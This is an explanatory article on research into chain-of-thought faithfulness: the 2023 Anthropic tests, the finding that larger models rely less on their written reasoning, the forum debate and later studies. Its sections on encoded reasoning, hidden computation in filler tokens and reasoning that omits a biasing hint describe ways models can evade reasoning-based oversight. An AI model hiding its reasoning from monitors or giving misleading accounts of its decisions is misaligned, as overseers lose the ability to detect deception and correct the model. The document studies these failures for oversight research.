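# Anthropic's 2023 finding that chain-of-thought faithfulness declines with model size

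## The 2023 paper and its four tests of stated reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before its final answer, often because the prompt contains a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Models usually answer hard questions better when they reason in writing first, and the written steps look like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the steps faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. The researchers, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, first altered a single large model's chains of thought in four ways and recorded what happened to its answers. Building on these tests, they compared models of different sizes and reported inverse scaling, which means that a property gets worse as models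 get larger. On most tasks, they found the largest model's reasoning less faithful than a mid-sized model's.

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, who went on to lead the 2023 study, proposed a safety strategy called "externalized reasoning oversight". The plan was to make a model think out loud and "use the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight" (quoted in Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*). People or automated tools would scan the text for deception, power-seeking or other reasoning they disapproved of, and could stop the model before it acted. This works only if the text contains the reasoning that determines what the model does. If a model settles on a dangerous action in its internal computation and then writes a respectable justification, the overseer misses the danger. Lanham therefore began with tests of whether a model's reasoning is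 authentic, and the 2023 paper grew out of that part of the plan.

### Faithfulness and reliance

The 2023 paper takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A chain of thought is therefore faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the process that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misstates the program's reasoning may be the worst case. Human raters can only assess plausibility, so Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using them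 to measure faithfulness. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find some input on which it fails.

The word "faithfulness" covers two different properties. Reliance is how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning, so that changing the text changes the answer. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the written reasoning correctly describes what drove the answer, even if the answer did not depend on the text. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, using "causal faithfulness" for the kind that requires dependence.

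Whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning and whether that reasoning reveals the causes of the answer are separate questions. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and afterwards writes that the postcode was the reason. The explanation is accurate, although the decision never depended on it. Now suppose a hint in the prompt inclines a model towards option B, and the model writes an argument for B that omits the hint, then bases its answer on that argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, but the argument doesn't reveal the hint's influence. Miles Turpin and colleagues had documented omissions of this sort earlier in 2023. Siegel and colleagues therefore warn that evidence of dependence doesn't show whether a reader can learn anything useful about the causes of the answer from the stated reasoning. In their 2025 paper,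 they class the 2023 experiments as work on causal faithfulness, meaning whether the answer relies on the stated reasoning.

### The model and the tasks

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its developers had trained it on ordinary text and then, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, to behave as a helpful assistant. The authors chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected explicit reasoning to help:

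- AQuA, a set of algebra word problems
- LogiQA, logic questions from China's civil-service examination
- MMLU, examination questions in 57 subjects
- HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a text
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions
- OpenBookQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, all school-level science

For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, with enough randomness for the chains to differ, and took the model's most likely answer after each one. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. Later reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, produce much longer ones. Accuracy was higher with a chain than without one on every task except HellaSwag.

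### Early answering and added mistakes

Two of the tests concern post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning written after the answer is settled. In the early answering test, the researchers cut a finished chain of thought before its first sentence, then after each sentence, and had the model answer from what remained. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain. Frequent matches at early cuts count against faithfulness, because the later sentences rarely changed the answer.

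The researchers used the area over the curve (AOC) to get one number per task. The curve shows how often the model's answer matched its full-chain answer when it received different shares of the chain. The AOC is the area between this curve and the 100% line. If the model answers the same way with no chain as with a full one, the curve stays at 100% and the area is zero. If the answers match only near the end of the chain, the area is large. The researchers calculated the AOC separately for chains of each length and took an average weighted by how common each length was.

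The second test keeps the chain but adds an error to it. A version of the model without the assistant training rewrote one sentence to include the error, and the assistant model continued the chain from there. The authors again compared the final answer with the original. If the answer stays the same, that counts against faithfulness, since the model may not be using the reasoning it wrote.

In one example, an AQuA question asks what percentage of a fictional population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, the correct answer (option D). The second sentence of the corrupted chain changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the error, calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, found no such option and chose C, 4.67%. (The paper calls this the closest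 option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6%.) The question still contained the correct figure of 24%, so the answer here followed the written reasoning.

Added mistakes give a noisier signal than truncation does. The model rewrites the remainder of the chain with some randomness, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the error. A model that spots the error and corrects it will keep its answer even though it was using the text closely. And by the authors' own check the rewriting produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, which leaves room for a fair number of failures. The two tests nevertheless ranked the tasks almost identically, as the results of Lanham and colleagues show:

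| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy gain from the chain (points) | Accuracy without chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 | 28 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 | 42 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 | 68 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 | 59 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 | 82 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 | 88 |
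| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 | 96 |

The results varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and the answers seldom settled before the last two steps. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The same-answer rate, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, was therefore above 90% on those three tasks. When the authors later compared model sizes, they used this rate as a substitute for the full tests that took less compute, and they read a high rate as low faithfulness.

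How much a model relied on its reasoning was only weakly linked to how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, yet the early-answering score was higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped. A model can still be relying on its reasoning when that reasoning leads it to a wrong answer.

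Lanham and colleagues offered two explanations for the high scores on AQuA and LogiQA. The first was that the model could not do either task well unaided, which may have made it more dependent on its written reasoning, whereas on ARC Easy it was right 96% of the time before writing anything. The second was that both tasks involve logical reasoning, where a conclusion visibly follows from the steps. They leaned towards the first, because models of different sizes relied on the reasoning to different degrees on the same task. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found that chain of thought produced large accuracy gains mainly on tasks involving mathematics or logic. AQuA fits that finding, but LogiQA is a logic test and showed hardly any gain.

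### Filler tokens and paraphrasing

A chain of thought might also help whatever its content, because each additional token gives the network another round of computation before it must answer. The model could in principle use that computation for reasoning it never writes down. To test this, the authors replaced the chain with a string of filler tokens, each a space followed by three periods. They varied the string's length in steps of five tokens, from zero up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. A rise in accuracy would have been evidence against faithfulness, but accuracy did not rise on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with longer strings, perhaps because the training data contained little text of this kind.

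The remaining possibility was encoded reasoning, in which the choice of words or punctuation carries information that a human reader would not notice. To test this, the researchers had a language model reword the opening part of each chain, and the original model continued from the new wording. The rewording model never saw the question, so it could not add help of its own. The researchers did not paraphrase whole chains because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which would have made the result trivial. If the phrasing had been carrying hidden information, accuracy should have dropped, but it stayed close to the original on almost all tasks.

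### Later work on filler tokens

Follow-up work initially supported the filler result. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, repeated the experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that the architecture allows a model to benefit from filler dots. They trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three number tuples in a list add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between question and answer, while models without the dots failed even with five times as many training steps. On a second, simpler problem, accuracy with dots was 94%. In the 3SUM solution Pfau and colleagues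 describe, each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer looks for a third tuple that cancels it.

That method works because the pairs are independent. Dots cannot replace a chain in which each step needs the previous step's result, and in theory a written chain extends what a transformer can compute much further than filler does. The skill was also hard to teach, since the small models learned it only from training examples that broke the problem into parallel pieces. Training on chains closer to ordinary human reasoning was not enough. On this evidence, a commercial model of the time was unlikely to have learned it by accident.

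More recent models have benefited from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning, after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Its accuracy was 50% when the filler was a repeated ellipsis, nearly the same string that had not helped models in 2023. On generated arithmetic, filler that counted to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not improve. Claude 3 Opus was the first model with a measurable gain from filler or repeated questions, so the change had been present for some time before anyone measured it.

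The effect extends beyond arithmetic. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions that chain facts together, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Filler raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

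By July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda had tested counting filler on 13 recent models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain on either, and GPT-5.5 was already close to perfect without filler. The gains were much smaller than those from an ordinary chain of thought on the same problems. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit survived when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. Some of the improvement must therefore come from a side effect of the longer prompt, such as a shift in the model's attention, rather than from hidden work on the question.

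In other cases the filler positions do hold relevant computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models whose internals are open to inspection. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers translated the models' internal states at the filler positions into the tokens they most resembled, then had another language model interpret the lists. This recovered the intermediate values of the calculation 82% to 94% of the time. They also copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question into another. On questions that added a number to a known fact, 13% of the answers switched to the answer for the question the states came from.

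The 2023 null result therefore still holds for the model and tasks that Lanham and colleagues used, but it no longer holds for language models in general, so anyone who wants to rule out hidden computation has to repeat the test on the model in question. The newer experiments show that a model can perform hidden computation, but they don't show that this happens when a model writes a normal chain of thought.

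Unlike Brauer and colleagues, who could look inside their models and compare what they found with known intermediate values, Lanham and colleagues had no independent view of their model's internal process. They named this as a key limitation because it meant they could not know whether a chain of thought was faithful to that process. They also could not say how much weight each test deserved relative to the others, or whether their list of possible failures was complete. They presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and did not claim that passing any of them proved the reasoning was faithful.

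## The comparison across model sizes and how it was read

Faithfulness varied widely between tasks, so Lanham and colleagues asked whether a different model would be more faithful on the tasks where the 175-billion-parameter model scored badly. If so, anyone who needed a trustworthy explanation, such as for a medical decision, could choose a model to suit the task. The researchers expected smaller models to do better. A large model can often predict the answer confidently before it writes any reasoning, so its chain of thought has little effect on the answer, whereas a smaller model may need the chain to reach its answer.

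### One measure in place of the four tests

The researchers measured only the same-answer rate at each model size instead of repeating their four tests. This is equivalent to the early answering test with only the first cut, which removes the whole chain. For a four-sentence chain, the full early answering test needs five answers, while the same-answer rate needs two. The added-mistakes test takes even more work because it also requires newly written chains.

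Lanham and colleagues said they switched measures to save computation. They justified the new measure as "highly predictive" of the results of both longer tests, citing the order in which AOC ranked the tasks. That ranking came only from the 175B model, where tasks with a high same-answer rate also tended to have a low AOC. It doesn't show that the rate still predicts the longer tests' results when the task stays the same and the model changes, which is the comparison they went on to use it for.

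The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and came from a series that Ganguli and colleagues had used earlier in 2023 to study moral self-correction. All had the same kind of assistant training as the model in the four tests.

### Results on the eight tasks

On seven of the eight tasks, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model did. On most tasks, measured faithfulness fell steadily from 13B to 175B. But on six tasks (all but AQuA and LogiQA), the 13B model had the lowest same-answer rate of any size, so it counted as more faithful than both smaller and larger models.

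Faithfulness therefore typically rises and then falls as models grow, a pattern Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) call "scaling-then-inverse-scaling". The 2023 abstract mentions only the fall, describing reasoning as less faithful on most tasks as models become larger and more capable. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reverses the result, citing it as larger models "generally showing higher faithfulness".

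Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smallest models could not yet use a chain of thought. The accuracy figures fit this, since models below 13B gained little or nothing from written reasoning. On four tasks (both ARC sets, HellaSwag and AQuA), the model size that gained the most accuracy from the chain of thought also changed its answers most often. Some overlap is unavoidable, because accuracy can't rise by ten points unless at least 10% of the answers change. Lanham and colleagues concluded that no task inherently produces unfaithful reasoning, and that faithful reasoning on a task seems to come only from models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)".

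### Addition problems

The authors checked this conclusion on addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, and the models had to write the total instead of choosing an option. In one sample, the 175B model added 264 and 964 by splitting 964 into 900 and 64. In another, it added eight two-digit numbers in pairs and then summed the four subtotals to get 492. The authors left out the 810M and 1.6B models, which did not reliably answer with an integer.

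On every set of addition problems, the same-answer rate rose with model size, and at any size it was higher for easier problems. Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that people who want faithful reasoning may have to use a less capable model than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

The turning point at 13 billion parameters did not appear in the addition results, possibly in part because of the answer format. A weak model that can't do a long sum will probably write one wrong total without a chain of thought and a different wrong total with one, so its answers rarely match, whereas two random guesses on a four-option question agree a quarter of the time. Under the paper's measure, the mismatched totals count as faithful reasoning, although they may only show that the model cannot add.

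### From an unchanged answer to unfaithful reasoning

The inverse-scaling claim rests on an observation and two inferences. Larger models more often give the same answer with and without chain-of-thought. "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" infers from this that more of the larger models' reasoning is post-hoc, and therefore that it is less faithful.

The observation is solid for these models above 13B. The inference that their reasoning is post-hoc is weaker, because a model may be able to get the same answer either from its own internal computation or from the chain. For example, a model might be able to work out 264 + 964 = 1,228 internally but still copy its answer from the last line when a chain is present. Deleting the chain would leave the answer at 1,228, but changing the last line to 1,328 would change it. The same-answer rate can't distinguish this model from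 one that ignores its chain, but the added-mistakes test can. On the 175B model, the AOC for added mistakes was higher than the AOC for early answering on all eight tasks. Models with two routes to the answer would produce that gap, but so would the randomness of the rewritten chains.

On the last inference, Lanham and colleagues concede that being post-hoc does not "exclude faithfulness". A model can settle on an answer and then accurately describe how it got there, as in the loan example. They make the more limited argument that there is no strong reason to expect reasoning to be faithful if it did not affect the answer, while reasoning that did affect the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful. By that argument, a high same-answer rate removes one reason for trusting the text but is not evidence that the text is false.

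### The accuracy ceiling

The measure also has a limit built into it. The calculation that follows is not in the 2023 paper, although it uses the paper's accuracy figures. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without the chain and *b* its accuracy with the chain. If each question has one right answer, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, either before or after the change. The share of answers that change can therefore be no larger than the two error rates added together:

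share of changed answers ≤ (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)

On ARC Easy, the 175B model scored 96% both with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, so at most about 8% of its answers could change (the 4% it got wrong in each condition). Lanham and colleagues found that fewer than 10% did, but with these accuracies the figure would have been below 10% even if the model had depended completely on its written reasoning.

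On ARC Challenge, with accuracies of 88% and 90%, the limit is 12% + 10% = 22%. On OpenBookQA, with 82% and 84%, it is 34%. The model changed fewer than 10% of its answers on these tasks too, although here the limit allowed more. The real maximum was probably lower, because a model reaches the limit only if it never gets the same question wrong both times, and a model that misses a hard question once is likely to miss it again. On AQuA, the two error rates add up to more than 100%, so accuracy sets no limit.

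The ceiling matters most when comparing models of different sizes, because accuracy usually rises with size. Suppose two models always take their final answer from the chain when they have one. The smaller model scores 50% without the chain and 80% with it, so at least 30% of its answers change. The larger model scores 95% without it and 98% with it, so at most 7% change. Both rely on their reasoning equally, but the same-answer rate makes the larger model look far less faithful. The addition experiment has the same weakness, because as a model approaches perfect accuracy on easy sums, its same-answer rate must approach 100% regardless of how it uses its chain.

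### The debate on LessWrong

On 18 July 2023 the authors presented the paper and a companion study on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. In their post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they wrote that larger models tend to "ignore the generated reasoning more often" and suggested that smaller models could give more transparency where the stakes are high.

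One commenter objected that choosing a smaller model would not solve the problem, because people care about faithfulness mainly to catch models that are trying to deceive them, and the largest models are likely to be the most dangerous deceivers. Almost everyone will also keep using whichever model performs best. The commenter thought the headline should have been that chain of thought becomes less useful for detecting deception as models grow. The same trend could also mislead researchers who test for deception by reading the chain, since larger models would appear more honest because their reasoning had become a worse guide to what they were doing.

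In *All of tamera's Comments + Replies*, Lanham answered that "we shouldn't trust CoT blindly" and that developers should measure its faithfulness on a given task before relying on it for oversight. If the largest model's reasoning is not faithful enough on that task, they should not use the model for high-stakes actions there, but they can look for a smaller model whose reasoning is faithful enough and that is still capable of the task.

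Lanham also argued that deceptive planning may take more sequential steps than an ordinary task. If developers use the largest models only on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, deception should be harder still, and so more likely to show up in the text. Lanham said this depends on the size results holding in general, so that a harder task never has less faithful reasoning than an easier one. The addition results support that condition, if one accepts the measure, but these experiments did not test whether it holds for deception. More recent filler-token studies weaken the argument further, since they show newer models doing some multi-step reasoning without writing it down.

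Another author replied that cost will keep people from using the largest model for everything, and that even the largest models showed no drop in faithfulness on some of the addition problems. In the paper, the same-answer rate rose with size on every set of sums, so the author presumably meant sums where the rise was very small. The author also argued that people will give models harder work as they improve, so there should always be tasks near the limit of a model's ability where it needs its written reasoning. A careful developer, the author added, may sometimes accept a less capable model in exchange for safety, for instance when using AI for alignment research.

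A second commenter thought the abstract too optimistic. Its last sentence claims that chain of thought can be faithful when the model size, the task and other conditions are "carefully chosen". The commenter, who had not read the whole paper, thought this implied that Anthropic knew how to choose them. The commenter wrote that the tests could detect some unfaithful reasoning but could not confirm that reasoning was faithful, and that a fairer ending would have called chain of thought unreliable and asked for more research, especially on larger models. The criticism is fair, since the researchers say they cannot know whether a chain is faithful to the model's internal process. Their post was more guarded than the abstract. They wrote in a footnote that nobody should expect chain of thought to be fully faithful or to capture everything the model knows.

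### Bowman's doubt about the size result

The most consequential criticism came from Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's authors. In a comment that appears in *All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the results did not clearly show faithfulness falling with size, only "less affirmative evidence for faithfulness at larger model sizes". He attributed this partly to predictable effects of the metric's design. He acknowledged that his reading contradicted a point in the authors' post.

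When another reader asked for more detail, Bowman separated two claims. The experiments show that deleting the chain of thought changes larger models' answers less. Anyone whose trust in chain of thought depends on the text being "load-bearing" should therefore find it less convincing in larger models, and Bowman was willing to call such text post-hoc "in at least some sense". But the experiments give no evidence that the text misleads readers about how the model reasons, for instance about what it would have answered if the question had been different. Larger models are better at these tasks, and each question has one correct answer, so a metric that can detect faithfulness only when the model makes mistakes will work poorly.

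A commenter proposed separating the effect of size from that of accuracy by plotting faithfulness against performance for each model. Bowman agreed with the diagnosis but expected the method to fail eventually, because the measure "gets noisier with better performance". When a model makes very few errors, the result depends on a handful of questions. Another suggestion was to compare models of different sizes at points in training where they performed equally well. Bowman questioned what this would settle, since "scale" in safety discussions usually means the best performance a developer can achieve. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether the largest models need their written reasoning, but the comparison is still needed to find out whether larger models make less use of the reasoning they write.

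Bowman's preferred next step was to run the added-mistakes test on all the model sizes. This would avoid the strict ceiling, because a corrupted chain can lead even a perfectly accurate model to a wrong answer. Some of the difficulty would remain, since a more capable model is also more likely to notice and correct the error. Bowman also favoured changing something in the prompt and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it, as Turpin and colleagues had done. But the teams behind the two Anthropic papers and the Turpin paper had been "shifting away from CoT-related work", for good reason in Bowman's view, and Bowman could not promise a follow-up.

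Bowman thought the findings, together with the Turpin results, gave "a pretty discouraging picture of standard CoT" for oversight. Looking for the right model size for each task could be extremely cumbersome, and Bowman considered new training methods with better guarantees of faithfulness more promising.

### Question decomposition

In the companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to improve faithfulness by having a model break each question into simpler subquestions. To answer whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model first generates subquestions about when each band formed, answers them (1996 and 2004), and then answers the original question.

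The researchers compared two versions of question decomposition with an ordinary chain of thought. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that does not contain the original question, then uses the collected answers to choose an option. A misleading hint in the original question can't affect the separate answers unless a subquestion repeats it.

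The tests used an assistant model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, with 300 questions from each of four tasks: OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, and two sets that call for several steps of reasoning, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. Radhakrishnan and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
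| Answers changed by an added mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (area over the curve, 0–100 scale) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy change with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness measures but was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary chain of thought. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without any reasoning. Ordinary chain of thought improved on that score by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition by only 2.1. The authors did not know whether training a model to decompose questions would narrow this gap, and in their forum post they said they had very low confidence that the gap would generalise.

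Chain-of-thought decomposition barely lowered accuracy. It made the model rely more on its written reasoning, but also made it easier to mislead. An added mistake changed the answer three times as often as it did with an ordinary chain of thought. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29.1 points, compared with 21.3 for an ordinary chain and 9.2 for factored decomposition. The researchers never found the model mentioning such a suggestion in its reasoning.

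The authors gave the three measures equal weight and ranked chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful than an ordinary chain. In the forum discussion (*All of Ansh Radhakrishnan's Comments + Replies*), Radhakrishnan accepted that a different weighting could reverse that order and said the team had no very compelling explanation of why decomposition helps. One possibility was that reasoning is harder for a model to ignore in an explicit question-and-answer format. The study used only one model, so it could not show whether decomposition would still help in larger models.

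## Repeating the measurement on other models and tasks

Outside researchers could not rerun the 2023 size comparison on the original models, because Anthropic offered the public only one size at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated it on three open model families. These were Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia DPO models from 70 million to 2.8 billion, and FLAN-T5 models from 77 million to 11 billion, along with the related 20B model FLAN-UL2. The study used the same eight multiple-choice tasks and sampling settings as the 2023 work.

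Inverse scaling reappeared in Llama 2. It must begin below 7B there, because the 7B model, the smallest, already had the lowest same-answer rate on most tasks. In Pythia, the same-answer rate fell and then rose with model size, as it had in 2023, but Bentham and colleagues put the turning point at about 1B. The rate fell from nearly 100% in the 70M model to about a third, and the later rise was slight. Between 1B and 2.8B, the rate went up on four of the eight tasks with the answer options in their original order, and on only one after the researchers had shuffled them. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend until they included FLAN-UL2, which raised the rate.

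They also repeated the addition experiment on Llama 2. If a model stops needing its written reasoning once a task becomes easy, the turning point should come at a smaller size for two-digit sums than for three-digit ones. Instead, the 13B model had the lowest same-answer rate on both. With only three sizes, they could easily have missed a difference.

### Letter preferences

The 70M Pythia model's same-answer rate of near 100% is suspicious because its accuracy was no better than guessing. It chose the same letter almost regardless of the question. This is easy to see on TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original data is always "A". The model scored 100% without any reasoning, and 26% once the options were shuffled.

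Bentham and colleagues corrected for such habits with a second measurement. They had each model answer without a chain of thought, shuffled the options, and had it answer again. The share of questions on which it kept the same letter became the divisor:

normalised rate = same-answer rate ÷ same-letter rate after shuffling

After this correction, Pythia's curve flattened, while Llama 2 still showed inverse scaling. The normalised rate also tracked accuracy closely. Across all models and tasks, R² (the share of variation in one that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for) was 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the uncorrected rate. The uncorrected rate correlated poorly with accuracy because the weakest and strongest models both had high same-answer rates, for different reasons.

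Bentham and colleagues thought a measure that tracks accuracy this closely was too crude to capture faithfulness. They rejected the idea that a model's reasoning becomes less faithful just because the model is more accurate, and advised against using the same-answer rate to assess faithfulness. They also suggested that capable models might give the same answer without the chain because the facts in it may already be stored in their parameters, where the models can use them without writing them down.

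### Does the division create the correlation?

Oddly, the formula can give a model with a lower same-answer rate a far higher normalised rate. On questions with four options, a model that always picks "A" has same-answer and same-letter rates of 100%, so its normalised rate is 1. An accurate model follows the content of the options, and after a random shuffle the correct option is under its old letter only a quarter of the time. If this model gives the same answer with and without a chain on 92% of questions, its normalised rate is 0.92 ÷ 0.25, or about 3.7.

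Dividing by the same-letter rate can therefore produce a correlation with accuracy by itself. If a model follows the content on a share *c* of the questions and picks "A" on the rest, its same-letter rate is 1 − 0.75*c*. If every such model had a same-answer rate of 80%, the normalised rate would rise from 0.8 for a model that ignores the content to 3.2 for one that always follows it. The paper's appendix shows that larger models keep the same letter less often, so the division raises their scores relative to those of small models.

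The same appendix has a test without any division. Bentham and colleagues put the options in one order for the answer without a chain and in another for the answer with it, then checked whether the model chose the same content. A habit of picking "A" now produces agreement only by chance. These are the results on ARC Easy:

| Model | Accuracy with chain, options reordered (%) | Same-answer rate, same order (%) | Same-answer rate, options reordered (%) |
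|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 26 | 99 | 25 |
| Pythia 410M | 29 | 84 | 26 |
| Pythia 1B | 23 | 34 | 23 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91 | 91 | 89 |

Across all tasks, R² between this rate and accuracy was 0.862, higher than with the division. So the division exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models, but the link to accuracy doesn't depend on it. Part of the link is unavoidable, because two sets of mostly correct answers must largely agree. Llama 2 70B was right about 92% of the time without a chain of thought and 91% with one, so its answers must match on at least 83% of the questions. Bentham and colleagues preferred the division because reordering changes both the order of the options and the presence of a chain.

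With the answer options reordered, Pythia's same-answer rates stay near chance at every size, so the high rates in the small Pythia models came from letter preferences. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this is also true of the small models in the 2023 study. The 2023 curve's rise among capable models still appears in Llama 2, whose same-answer rate went up between 7B and 70B on all eight tasks with reordered options, compared with six when the order was the same for both answers.

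### A task with known steps

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly which intermediate results a model needs, so it is hard to say how a change in its reasoning should affect its answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids this problem with a synthetic puzzle. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model gets a list of 2 to 24 swaps. After each swap, it writes which letter is in each box. A program can compute every correct line, and a random guess at the final arrangement has a 1 in 24 (4.2%) chance of being right.

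To measure reliance, Xin gave the model the opening steps of a solution, with the last step changed to a wrong but possible arrangement, and let it continue. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2. The correct line is B, A, C, D, but the edited line is C, A, B, D. The next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4. A model that works from the text will write C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track of the boxes itself will write B, A, D, C. Xin counted a model as following the edit if its remaining steps and answer were all consistent with the false line.

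The study covered 25 open-weight models, with 1,800 problems each: ten Qwen3 models (five sizes, before and after assistant-style training), three Gemma 3 models, three Llama 3 models, eight training checkpoints of OLMo 2, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. The table gives the results for the models with assistant training:

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit point (%) | Correct without steps, 2 swaps (%) | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps (%) | Followed the edit (%) |
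|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93 | 23 | 5 | 85 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 46 | 5 | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 45 | 5 | 94 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 58 | 4 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40 | 11 | 5 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 20 | 4 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 43 | 5 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 27 | 4 | 73 |

In every family, larger models followed the edit more often. The Qwen3 models without assistant training followed it 16% of the time at 0.6B and 97% at 14B, and from 4B upwards, assistant training changed the rate by at most three points. Step accuracy predicted reliance better than size did, with a correlation of 0.99 across all 25 models. Models of different sizes with similar step accuracy, such as Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B, followed the edit equally often.

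The correlation may be that strong simply because a model that can't track the boxes also can't carry a false arrangement forward correctly. Qwen3 0.6B followed the edit 18% of the time and returned to the true sequence only 3% of the time. Otherwise it mostly wrote a different wrong arrangement or no readable answer. Its low score therefore reflects inability to do the task more than independence from the text.

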